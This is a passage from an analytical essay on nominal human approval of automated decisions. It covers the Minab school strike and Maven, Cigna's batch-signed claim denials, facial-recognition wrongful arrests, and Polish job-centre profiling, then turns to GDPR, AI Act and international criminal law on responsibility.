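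The approvers had one clue that didn't depend on knowing about the school. CNN's sources said the databases carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date, and senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency". The commanders did not want to delay the target lists much at the start of the war, according to Consortium News' *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (2026). In the checking model used for Gaza, old data raises p, the share of recommendations that are bad, so even a general warning that names no building is a good reason to check. The rush raised s, the penalty for slowing the work.

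Under US doctrine, commanders can also request target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping this step on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. It is still unclear whether Central Command requested it.

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If a basic check took an analyst half an hour per target, comparing its entry with a recent image and an online map, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about 13 people working a 40-hour week. The work would probably have taken longer, since some sites need long study and the full list must have held more than the first day's targets. Even so, it seems a small amount of work for a military that had probably been planning a possible Iran campaign for months.

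The crew that launched the missiles probably had the least chance of noticing that the target was a school, since crews normally work from coordinates that others supply. The crew members were also humans in the loop, but they had almost no information about what was at those coordinates.

### Maven's part in the strike

The campaign's central software was the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite and drone imagery, radar signals and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield and proposes which unit should attack a target and with what weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Techyes reports that an official told the journalist Katrina Manson the technology had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that adding language models had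 raised it to as many as 5,000.

Maven was meant to solve a real problem. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of Maxar's imagery. Software that compares images is a sensible response, and it might well have detected the playground if someone had used it to check Minab.

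There is no good evidence that AI originally picked out the school. Early suspicion fell on Claude, Anthropic's language model, which was embedded in Maven. Some reports said Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but Forecast International considers one such description of its role inaccurate. Albergotti's sources said that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and that the military mainly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets. The school was a fixed site on a decades-old list, so AI was not needed to find it. Maven may still have passed the error along, and heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* relays reports that Maven adopted the wrong classification from the database.

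According to Erfan's summary of the September 2026 Bloomberg investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff reportedly expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it raised no flag on Minab.

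This would be an especially bad case of an error of omission, because Maven may never have been meant to do what its users thought it was doing. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers have missed.

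Erfan sees the new feature as a fix for the gap that contributed to the strike. But a company may sensibly add a safeguard after any accident, so the feature doesn't prove that the old software malfunctioned. A better alarm also might not have saved the school. If CNN's sources are right, commanders went ahead even though the military already had warnings about old data.

### The programme meant to prevent such mistakes

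Until early 2025 the Pentagon was building up its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. It began with an action plan in August 2022, a year after a US missile killed an aid worker and nine of his relatives in Kabul. According to ProPublica, its staff would have prepared for a war with Iran by mapping where civilians lived and moved, and by updating the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. After a strike, they would have assessed reports of civilian deaths and used the lessons in training.

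The plan also provided for red teams, which look for other explanations of the evidence before an attack to guard against mistaken identification. Red teams have a different incentive from ordinary reviewers because their job is to find mistakes, whereas commanders who want a long target list may see an ordinary reviewer's doubts as an obstruction.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "lethality" the department's priority, and most of the programme's staff soon left or moved to other work:

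| | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole department | About 200 | Fewer than 20 |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | About 40 | 9 |
| Central Command's team | 10 | 1, with "a handful" of posts refilled for the Iran campaign |

The figures for the Center, which coordinated the programme, come from the *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), published by the Department of War (legally still the Department of Defense). According to the report, the Center had been developing a layer for Maven that displayed information about civilians. In one exercise, an AI assistant linked to Maven cut the time staff needed to validate this information by 97 percent. With accurate data, such a layer could have shown the school on the same screen as the target.

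According to Bloomberg's sources, no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who led the Center's assessments of civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts had also stopped its work on updating the no-strike lists.

Even the full programme might not have saved the school. The false entry was years older than the cuts, and it survived more than two years in which the programme was growing. Bryant said that while he worked at the Pentagon, people there knew the no-strike list was out of date. Former staff also tend, understandably, to believe in what they built. The cuts removed a chance of catching the error, but nobody can say with confidence how large that chance was.

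The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) examined the programme in a report dated 13 May. Some of the trouble began before Hegseth took office. The department was slow to hire qualified people, the steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each task until December 2024, and users who tested the planned data platform found it unusable. Still, by February 2025 the department had mostly completed seven of the plan's eleven objectives and partly completed the other four. By the end of September it had not fully completed any of them.

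The events in between fit Wood's account of toleration. In February 2025 two senior officials proposed abolishing or sharply reducing parts of the programme. Hegseth had not announced a decision on either proposal as of April 2026, but the steering committee stopped meeting, the Army stopped paying for the data platform, and one command had largely given up its civilian harm staff and functions by March 2025. The written policy, Instruction 3000.17, remained in force while the programme lost the people who were supposed to carry it out.

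The inspector general concluded that the department "may not comply" with this policy, which federal law requires it to have, because it lacked many of the necessary people and tools. Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report* describes this more strongly, as a finding that the Pentagon is breaking the law. The investigators finished their fieldwork in September 2025, so their report covers the department's readiness before the war and does not examine the Minab strike.

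The inspector general recommended a plan for complying with the law. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued that none was needed because the department had already appointed the official the law requires and still kept the Center open with full-time staff. The inspector general replied that the official must also oversee compliance, and left the recommendation unresolved. A Pentagon spokesperson told Stars and Stripes (2026) that the department remained committed to minimising civilian harm. On the day the report came out, according to The Intercept (2026), the commander overseeing the Iran war dismissed reports of civilian casualties and said the US had no means of corroborating some of them. The programme's assessment teams and data platform were meant to help corroborate such reports.

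### Why it can be both human error and AI error

In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that the strike was due to "human error in wartime". Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since it can compare more images and search more documents than people can. AI could plausibly have avoided it, but the military had AI at the time and the school was destroyed anyway.

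The two labels partly answer different questions. The record was wrong because people failed to update it. Maven may be part of the reason nobody caught the error before the missiles were launched, because it allowed a pace that left less time for checking and some staff thought it was checking for them. A person's mistaken belief about what a machine will do belongs under both labels. The historian Kevin Baker, whom Techyes quotes from the Guardian, wrote that "a chatbot did not kill those children", but he also blamed the speed of the system that people had built around an unreliable database.

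In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) faults the Pentagon's process for choosing targets and argues that AI makes a bad process more dangerous by spreading its errors faster. Adding a human to the loop does not fix the process, in Crootof's view, because people defer to machines and software can mislead them. Crootof cites research in which half of all incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan were attributed to misidentification, so the problem is much older than Maven.

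Crootof also gives the USS Vincennes as an example of automation bias, saying that the ship's system displayed the Iranian airliner as a fighter jet. Kahn and colleagues use the same disaster as an example of a crew rejecting a correct output. Scholars still disagree about whether the crew or the system failed in 1988, so it would be unwise to expect the Minab investigation to divide the blame clearly between people and software.

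Crootof's explanation fits the evidence best because it can account for the isolated note, the bypassed warnings and the misplaced trust in Maven. Its weakness is that everyone who took part in a faulty process can use the process as an excuse. A US official told CNN that the failures went back years and involved "multiple layers of potential missteps". That may be true, but particular commanders reportedly decided, shortly before the war, to bypass the warnings. Other commanders could have decided differently with the same software and the same old database.

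Crootof proposes strengthening the incentives on the institution, including by compensating civilians harmed in wartime accidents. Neither international nor domestic law currently guarantees them compensation or any other remedy. In a March statement, *Iran* (2026), Human Rights Watch argued that relying on such old intelligence was itself a failure to take all feasible precautions. Whether it could amount to a war crime depends on what individuals knew and intended.

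### What the United States has admitted

Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the military's standard damage assessment indicated that the US was responsible, according to CNN's sources. On 11 March, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reported that a preliminary assessment had found the US at fault and that a formal investigation was under way. An officer from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a report in April. Central Command then held on to the report, and Hegseth said that the department would release it "when the appropriate time is right".

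President Donald Trump said on 7 March that Iran had carried out the strike. Months later he said, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have been the cause, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of US missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

Members of Congress from both parties have asked for the findings, and some senators tried to withhold Hegseth's travel money until they received them. As of 26 November, the US government had neither formally accepted responsibility nor published the findings, according to Iran's state-run Press TV. Press TV has an obvious interest in the matter, but no American announcement seems to have contradicted its report. There is no public record of anyone being charged or disciplined. After the Kabul strike in 2021, by comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave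 details in less than a month.

The damage assessment normally has a third stage, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency studies all the relevant imagery and intelligence. By early July nobody had ordered it. A US official told CNN that the formal investigation replaced it, but other sources said both could have gone ahead and that skipping this stage was unprecedented for such a prominent strike. One source said leaders wanted to avoid a repeat of 2025, when the agency's study of strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's capabilities. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job, which gives analysts a reason to be cautious about reporting unwelcome results.

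The secrecy may also have affected later strikes. The investigators interviewed service members who had been involved, and the interviews could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran. According to CNN's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see the answers.

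## Human approval in policing, insurance and welfare

Armies can keep their targeting records secret for years. Insurers, police forces and welfare offices find this harder, because patients sue, defendants have lawyers, and courts can order them to hand over documents. Their records therefore give a closer view of what reviewers do. The records also suggest that nominal approval has little to do with how advanced the software is, since the systems at the American insurer Cigna and in Poland's job centres did little more than check a list or add up points.

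### Doctors who signed denials in batches

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors were signing such rejections without opening the patients' files. A system called PXDX compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable, and marked the claim for denial when the two didn't match. Doctors then signed the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said that a batch of 50 took 10 seconds.

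In two months of 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000.

Cigna could profit from denying small claims because its doctors skipped the review that the law required. Former executives said that processing a denial could cost a few hundred dollars if a nurse and a doctor looked at it, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the list. It expected to deny about 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. If a full review cost $200, reviewing them would have cost more than $3.5 million, and Cigna would have lost money.

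The doctors' own motives are less clear. There is no public evidence that Cigna paid them per denial. Cigna complained that ProPublica's article portrayed doctors as having an incentive to deny care, and ProPublica replied that it had not said so. But the doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases, and a doctor who opened every file would have looked much slower than colleagues who opened none.

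Patients bore the cost of mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received a $350 bill for a blood test that had correctly found a vitamin D deficiency. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previous record of a deficiency, although he would almost certainly have needed a test to get one. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test. In one document, the company estimated that only 5 percent of patients would appeal a PXDX denial. In the checking model used for Gaza, such a low appeal rate makes q, the chance of punishment, very small. The punishment, L, was also small, since a company that lost an appeal mostly just paid the bill.

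Cigna says that the system speeds up payment for routine tests, that it denies nobody care because it operates only after treatment, and that savings go to its clients. It also says it is "incorrect" that its doctors reject claims without examining them. Many of the denials may have been justified, and there is no published error rate. The chair of a congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans, a different business, appealed about a fifth of denials of advance approval and won about 80 percent of those appeals. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the share of all denials that were wrong may have been much lower than 80 percent.

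Patients sued Cigna in July 2023. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that a federal judge dismissed some claims but let those for unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty go forward, because Cigna's own terms required a doctor to evaluate the need for care. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PXDX is an "algorithm". The *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp Joint Stipulation* (2026) shows that by August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents and the two sides were still arranging to question witnesses. The case had not yet resolved whether a 1.2-second signature counts as a review.

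### Arrests that began with a face match

Police facial recognition software compares a picture of a suspect with a collection of photographs, often mug shots, and lists the people who look most similar. A detective then decides whether to pursue any of them. Departments commonly require other evidence before an arrest. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) found 23 departments with records detailed enough to check. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against department rules.

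One of those people was Christopher Gatlin of St. Louis. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform, and months later a detective uploaded a blurry image of one of them, partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The software returned several names, including Gatlin's. Officers showed six photographs to the guard, who had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. The guard first pointed to another man. An officer then encouraged him to picture the last two men in a stocking cap, and he chose Gatlin.

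That choice was the only evidence in the complaint. The detective said in court that this was not a reliable way to identify a suspect. Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on release. A judge threw out the identification in February 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges the next month.

The lineup wasn't an independent check on the face match. The software searches for faces that resemble the suspect, so a witness may well mistake an innocent person it finds for the suspect too. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), attribute at least seven wrongful arrests to lineups that a face match had tainted in this way. Adding another person achieves little if that person is exposed to the same error, as with the hypothetical reviewers at Minab who all read the same false entry.

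Reviewers may also be less careful because they expect someone else to check. A trained examiner for the state of Michigan picked Robert Williams's face out of hundreds that facial recognition software had returned, and Detroit police arrested him partly on that basis. The state later said it relied on investigators to corroborate its leads.

Sometimes the person who gives the final approval doesn't know that software was involved. Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had circulated a picture of the suspect, and someone on the mailing list ran it through facial recognition and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county how she had been identified, but told police in two other counties only that she had been "recognized". Detectives compared the photographs,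 thought they looked similar, and did not check where she had been. According to the ACLU, police then concealed the face match from the court when they applied for a warrant. A judge who knew about the match might have asked for other evidence.

A facial recognition match gives a detective the chance to close a stalled case. The judge in Gatlin's case thought the detective had been overzealous in trying to solve it. Woodbridge, New Jersey, and Detroit each paid $300,000 to a man their police had wrongly arrested. These payments came from civil settlements, not prosecutions of officers.

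Police credit facial recognition software with solving many difficult cases. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, investigators backed up face matches with phone locations and social media posts, and more than 1,200 convictions followed. Nobody knows what share of matches lead to wrongful arrests, because most departments don't have to disclose that they use the software. Yu and Wessler list 14 people wrongly arrested after false matches. Three of them were arrested after the Post published its investigation, including a New York man who was eight inches taller than the suspect.

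Detroit no longer lets officers seek an arrest warrant based only on a face match and a photo lineup, and Indiana has passed a similar law. This seems better than asking officers to be careful, because it requires evidence that the software cannot have influenced.

### Clerks who kept the computer's answer

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three groups, called profiles. A clerk asked 16 questions and chose each answer from a fixed list, and the software added information already on file, such as age and education. It gave each answer up to eight points, combined the points into scores, and recommended a profile. People in the third profile lost access to most ordinary help, such as training and subsidised jobs.

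Clerks made the final decision, but estimates of how often they changed the computer's result range from 0.6 percent to just under 4 percent. They had to write a justification only if they disagreed with the computer, the same imbalance that worried Sterz and colleagues.

A low override rate doesn't prove that clerks deferred blindly, since a good tool would rarely need correcting. But 44 percent of staff called this one useless in their everyday work, according to an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). The rate also misses hidden disagreement, because some clerks chose answers that would produce the profile they wanted, and the records would show this as agreement with the computer. GISWatch reports that the computer's role varied greatly, from making the decision in some offices to only informing it in others. *How Context Matters*,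 a study of the same system, finds that policy, workplace organisation, professional norms and technology all affected how well clerks could oversee it.

Even an attentive clerk could do little about the formula. The labour ministry had tuned it to put about 60 percent of people in the second profile and 20 percent in each of the others, and in 2015 it changed the targets to 70 and 15. The ministry was using the profiles to distribute a small budget, though the law required help to match individual needs. The questionnaire also counted willingness to work without a contract, which Polish labour law does not allow, as a sign of a good attitude. A clerk who applied these rules perfectly would have resembled the officer in Gaza who correctly approves a strike under lenient rules.

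The ministry gained control over spending without finding more money. The people who lost out did not know how the scoring worked, and according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, they could not appeal against the profile. Pressure from outside ended the system. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained the formula through the courts and campaigned against it, and Poland's human rights commissioner took the case to the constitutional court. In 2018 the court found a violation of the constitution, on the narrow ground that parliament should have specified in a statute which personal data were involved. The government dropped the system the following year.

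### Whether overseers correct a biased system

Many oversight rules rest on the hope that people will catch unfairness as well as mistakes. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, 2024).

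The researchers had 528 members of the public solve sums and then play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to pay back. They used the results to train AI models that predicted who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat, while the "fair" models ignored both. Each professional then chose between applicants in 12 pairs, either alone or with recommendations from one type of model. The professionals given the generic AI knew that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

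The warning did not help much, and participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI it turned into a preference for men. Neither AI removed the bias against Italians.

This happened even though participants didn't follow the AI closely. When it rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore see more algorithm aversion than automation bias. A reviewer can apparently reject many recommendations and still pass on the system's prejudice, because the rejections aren't concentrated on the biased ones.

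The overseers were also biased. When asked before seeing any applicants, both Germans and Italians tended to prefer their compatriots. These preferences influenced their choices about equally whether they had a fair AI, a generic AI or no AI, so the human bias was added to whatever the AI recommended. An overseer who shared the AI's prejudice would have had little reason to correct it, and one who didn't might have overridden it for an equally bad reason, like the racist admissions officer imagined by Sterz and colleagues.

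Pay may also have influenced the participants' choices. It depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed, with no reward for fairness, and most participants would have earned more by following either AI every time, including the discriminatory one. Many real recruiters and lenders are in a similar position. In interviews with 13 of the participants, the professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. The sample of 13 volunteers is small, but the interviews are some evidence that R, the chance of refusal, can be low in an ordinary office where no one is giving violent orders.

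The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. This is awkward for EU law, which relies on human oversight in several places.

### How the law can reward a signature

Cigna's doctors signed denials because the law required a doctor, and European data protection law can create a similar demand for human signatures. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract or made with the person's explicit consent. In those two cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene, give their side and contest the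 decision.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank's computer rejects a loan application by itself, Article 22 applies. If an employee presses "confirm" first, the bank can argue that it doesn't. An operator may therefore avoid a set of legal duties by having someone spend a second or two confirming each decision, and it has no legal reason to want that person to look closely.

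European regulators anticipated this in joint guidelines, adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018, which say that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's results without any real influence on them does not count as human involvement. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) similarly defines human intervention by competence and authority. That definition roughly covers two of Sterz and colleagues' conditions, power and knowledge, but leaves out whether the reviewer has any reason to refuse.

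The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in legal protection, because the agency could say it had decided nothing and the bank could not explain the score.

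The SCHUFA judgment matters because it means a score can count as the decision if the person who formally decides relies on it heavily enough. By the same reasoning, a score that Polish clerks accepted at least 96 percent of the time looks a lot like the decision itself, although the GDPR also lets national law authorise automated decisions if it includes suitable safeguards. The court didn't say how heavy the reliance has to be, and the operator usually holds the records that would show it. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) cites Ruschemeier and Hondrich's argument that the legal line between automated and human decisions is too simple, because automation bias can distort a decision that a human formally controls. The judgment partly supports this argument.

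### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act sets standards for the oversight itself. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that overseers are also expected to protect fundamental rights, which is harder than catching inaccurate outputs because people disagree about what a fair result would be. It also suggests that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove that automation bias has occurred.

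Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to monitor how the system performs, and to keep its logs for at least six months. These duties could improve N, by helping reviewers notice problems, and H, by giving them the authority to act. They do less for R, because neither article stops an employer from ranking reviewers by speed or expecting them to approve nearly everything. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly finds that both laws fall short on the quality of oversight.

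Article 14 of the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a face match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can waive this requirement for the police as disproportionate. Even when it applies, two officers comparing the same pair of lookalikes could easily make the same mistake. When police search recorded footage, Article 26 forbids them to make a decision with adverse legal effects based "solely" on the match. Gatlin's arrest might have passed that test, since the police also had the guard's statement.

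Polish profiling and PXDX might fall outside the Act altogether. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, which fairly describes a points table or a list of diagnoses. The GDPR is broader here, because Article 22 covers automated processing of personal data however simple the program is.

The Act also doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An EU army could use its own version of Lavender or Maven without complying with Article 14 or 26. The exclusion depends on the purpose, so the Act would apply to the same software if a police force used it against ordinary crime.

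The oversight duties also do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but amendments that year postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as policing, recruitment and access to public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Whether a weak reviewer is better than none

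Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when agencies follow them. In Green's view, people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, such as spotting a bad recommendation. But the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial tools look acceptable, so agencies adopt them with a false sense of security, and both agencies and vendors can shift blame to the staff who use them. Green wants institutions to justify a tool and its planned oversight before anyone uses it.

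Article 22 is a literal example of the second step, since a signature may turn a restricted kind of decision into an ordinary one. In Poland, the ministry could describe its formula as advice to clerks. It is harder to show that oversight rules cause agencies to adopt tools they would otherwise have rejected. Poland's ministry wanted to control spending and might have gone ahead without the clerks. Cigna also had a financial motive, since PXDX's designer estimated the savings in billions of dollars.

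A weak reviewer may also be considerably better than none. The fraud findings of Michigan's MIDAS system, for instance, were wrong about half as often when a person was involved. Unlike software, a person can also change their mind when someone confronts them. Maryland police had pressured a probation officer into confirming that Alonzo Sawyer was the man in a video of an assault. Sawyer's wife drove 90 miles to see the officer, who apologised and retracted the statement, and Sawyer got out of jail.

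A promise of human review can help people in court even if it isn't kept. Cigna's patients can pursue part of their case because the company had promised that a doctor would evaluate claims. They might have had less to sue over if it had said that a computer would decide.

These benefits are real, but they depend on the person affected knowing that something went wrong and having the energy to fight. If 5 percent of patients appeal and every appeal succeeds, 95 percent of wrongful denials still stand, unless patients with good cases are more likely to appeal. The result also depends on who hears the appeal. Van Terheyden lost before a second Cigna doctor and won only when an outsider reviewed his case. Unemployed Poles had a human decision-maker but could not appeal.

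In Europe, a nominal human reviewer can leave people with fewer rights than a fully automated decision would. If a computer alone rejects a loan applicant under the contract exception, Article 22 lets the applicant demand human intervention and contest the decision. But if a clerk has signed the rejection without reading it, the bank can argue that the applicant has already had a human decision and that Article 22 gives no right to another.

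## Who is criminally responsible, the approver or the commander

When a strike kills the wrong people, investigators can use the approval log to identify who approved it. To convict that person, prosecutors also have to prove the mental element of the crime, meaning what the person knew or intended, and a log that records only a click and a time is little evidence of that.

### What the approver must have known

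The main text is the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC). Article 8 makes it a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, civilian objects or school buildings that are not military objectives. It also criminalizes launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage expected. Many other violations of the laws of war are not crimes in themselves. For example, an army must take all feasible precautions to verify its targets, but failing to do so does not automatically make anyone a war criminal.

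Article 30 sets intent and knowledge as the usual mental element. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are "aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events", which is a much higher bar than being aware that it might occur. According to Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025), the ICC confirmed in the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader, that Article 30 excludes recklessness, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk.

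Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excuses a person if it negates the mental element, so an honest mistake is usually a complete defence. An officer who trusts a screen that labels a man a fighter does not know that he is a civilian, however careless the officer's belief. Automation bias is dangerous because it stops people from doubting, but it also protects them in court, since an officer who trusted the software completely has a better defence than one who had doubts. An officer who left the footage unopened for fear of what it might show is a harder case, and Article 30 has no express rule for it.

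Other judges have accepted a lower standard. General Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb troops who shelled and sniped at civilians in besieged Sarajevo between 1992 and 1994. In 2003 a UN court, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), sentenced him to 20 years in prison, which the appeal judges raised to life. The trial judgment, ICTY's *Case No. IT-98-29-T*, interprets Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that makes it a grave breach to attack civilians "wilfully". The judges held that this includes recklessness, where an attacker is not certain of the result but "accepts the possibility of it happening". It does not include negligence, where the attacker never thinks about the result.

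The Galić judges also held that a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, but that to convict the attacker, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the circumstances could have believed the victim was a combatant. More generally, it must show that the attacker "was aware or should have been aware" that the victims were civilians. "Should have been aware" sounds like negligence, which the same judgment rules out, and the tribunal's summary of the case, ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), omits those words. Later judges kept them. The 2016 judgment on the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, quoted by the legal database Case Matrix Network, repeats both parts of the test.

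The ICC does not have to follow the ICTY, and the US military defines "willfully" more narrowly than the Galić judges did. Kumar (2026) explains in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that the military generally takes the word to mean deliberately. After American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the laws of war but committed no war crime, a label it said was typically reserved for intentional acts.

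A recklessness standard would reach some approvers. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong and doesn't open the available evidence arguably accepts the possibility of killing a civilian. But Asser Institute's *New publication* (2021) summarises research by the lawyer Marta Bo, which found that even this standard would often fail when people rely on AI to choose targets. Bo favours counting such risk-taking as intent in some circumstances. The standard can still fail because recklessness requires awareness of a risk, and working with the system changes what people are aware of.

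### Orders and pressure as excuses

An approver may also claim to have been following orders. The Nuremberg tribunal did not accept orders as a defence, although they could reduce a sentence. Article 33 of the Rome Statute is slightly more lenient. It excuses someone who followed an unlawful order if they had a legal duty to obey it, they did not know it was unlawful, and it was not "manifestly unlawful". Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

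The best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order comes from Benjamin Halevy, an Israeli judge who ruled on the 1956 massacre of Arab villagers at Kafr Qasim. He wrote that a warning should fly above such an order "like a black flag". The court also held that soldiers need not examine the legality of every order in detail. Calley's orders at My Lai were easy to recognise as unlawful because the soldiers could see whom he wanted them to shoot. It is much harder to tell whether an order to clear a list of map references is unlawful.

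The defense of superior orders seldom decides an approver's case. If the officer knew that the people in the house were civilians, the defense fails because an order to kill them was manifestly unlawful. An officer who did not know this probably lacked the mental element of the crime, and so doesn't need the defense.

The defence matters more when the facts are clear but the law is not. Israel's order of 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilian lives to kill a junior fighter. An officer who relied on it could argue that the limit was not manifestly unlawful. The commanders who set the limit could argue instead that they did not know the expected deaths would be clearly excessive. The word "clearly" makes this argument considerably easier, especially since the statute compares the deaths with the overall military advantage.

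Ordinary workplace pressure is no excuse, because duress under Article 31 requires a threat of death or serious bodily harm. An angry superior or a lost promotion doesn't qualify, although Milgram's experimenter got many people to continue with much less pressure.

### When a commander answers for a subordinate's crime

Command responsibility makes superiors criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates, even if they neither ordered nor wanted them. A prosecutor has to prove four elements:

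- A subordinate committed a crime.
- The superior had effective control over the subordinate, meaning the practical ability to prevent or punish the crime.
- The superior knew about the crime, or had a sufficient reason to know.
- The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, punish it or refer it to the authorities.

Article 28 of the Rome Statute also requires that the crime result from the superior's failure to exercise control properly.

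Effective control depends on real power more than on rank, so a militia leader with no formal rank may have it and a general whose troops ignore him may not. Control should be fairly easy to prove in a targeting centre, where the commander can lower a quota, replace a reviewer or stop using the software. But the subordinate has to be a person. The title of a 2023 article by the lawyer Alessandra Spadaro begins *A Weapon Is No Subordinate*, and a program that recommends targets is not one either.

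Courts and treaties have differed most over the third element, knowledge:

| Case or text | What the superior must have known |
|---|---|
| Yamashita, 1945–46 | Unclear; the crimes were widespread and the commander made no effective attempt to discover and control them |
| Medina, 1971 | Actual knowledge |
| Additional Protocol I, 1977 | Knew, or had information that should have led to that conclusion |
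| Čelebići, 1998 and 2001 | Knew, or had information available that gave reason to investigate |
| Rome Statute, military commanders | Knew, or should have known in the circumstances |
| Rome Statute, other superiors | Knew, or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated the crimes |

General Tomoyuki Yamashita commanded Japanese forces in the Philippines while they murdered tens of thousands of civilians. He said he had lost contact with many of his troops. An American military commission convicted him without making clear whether it believed he had known about the killings. The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged him in 1946.

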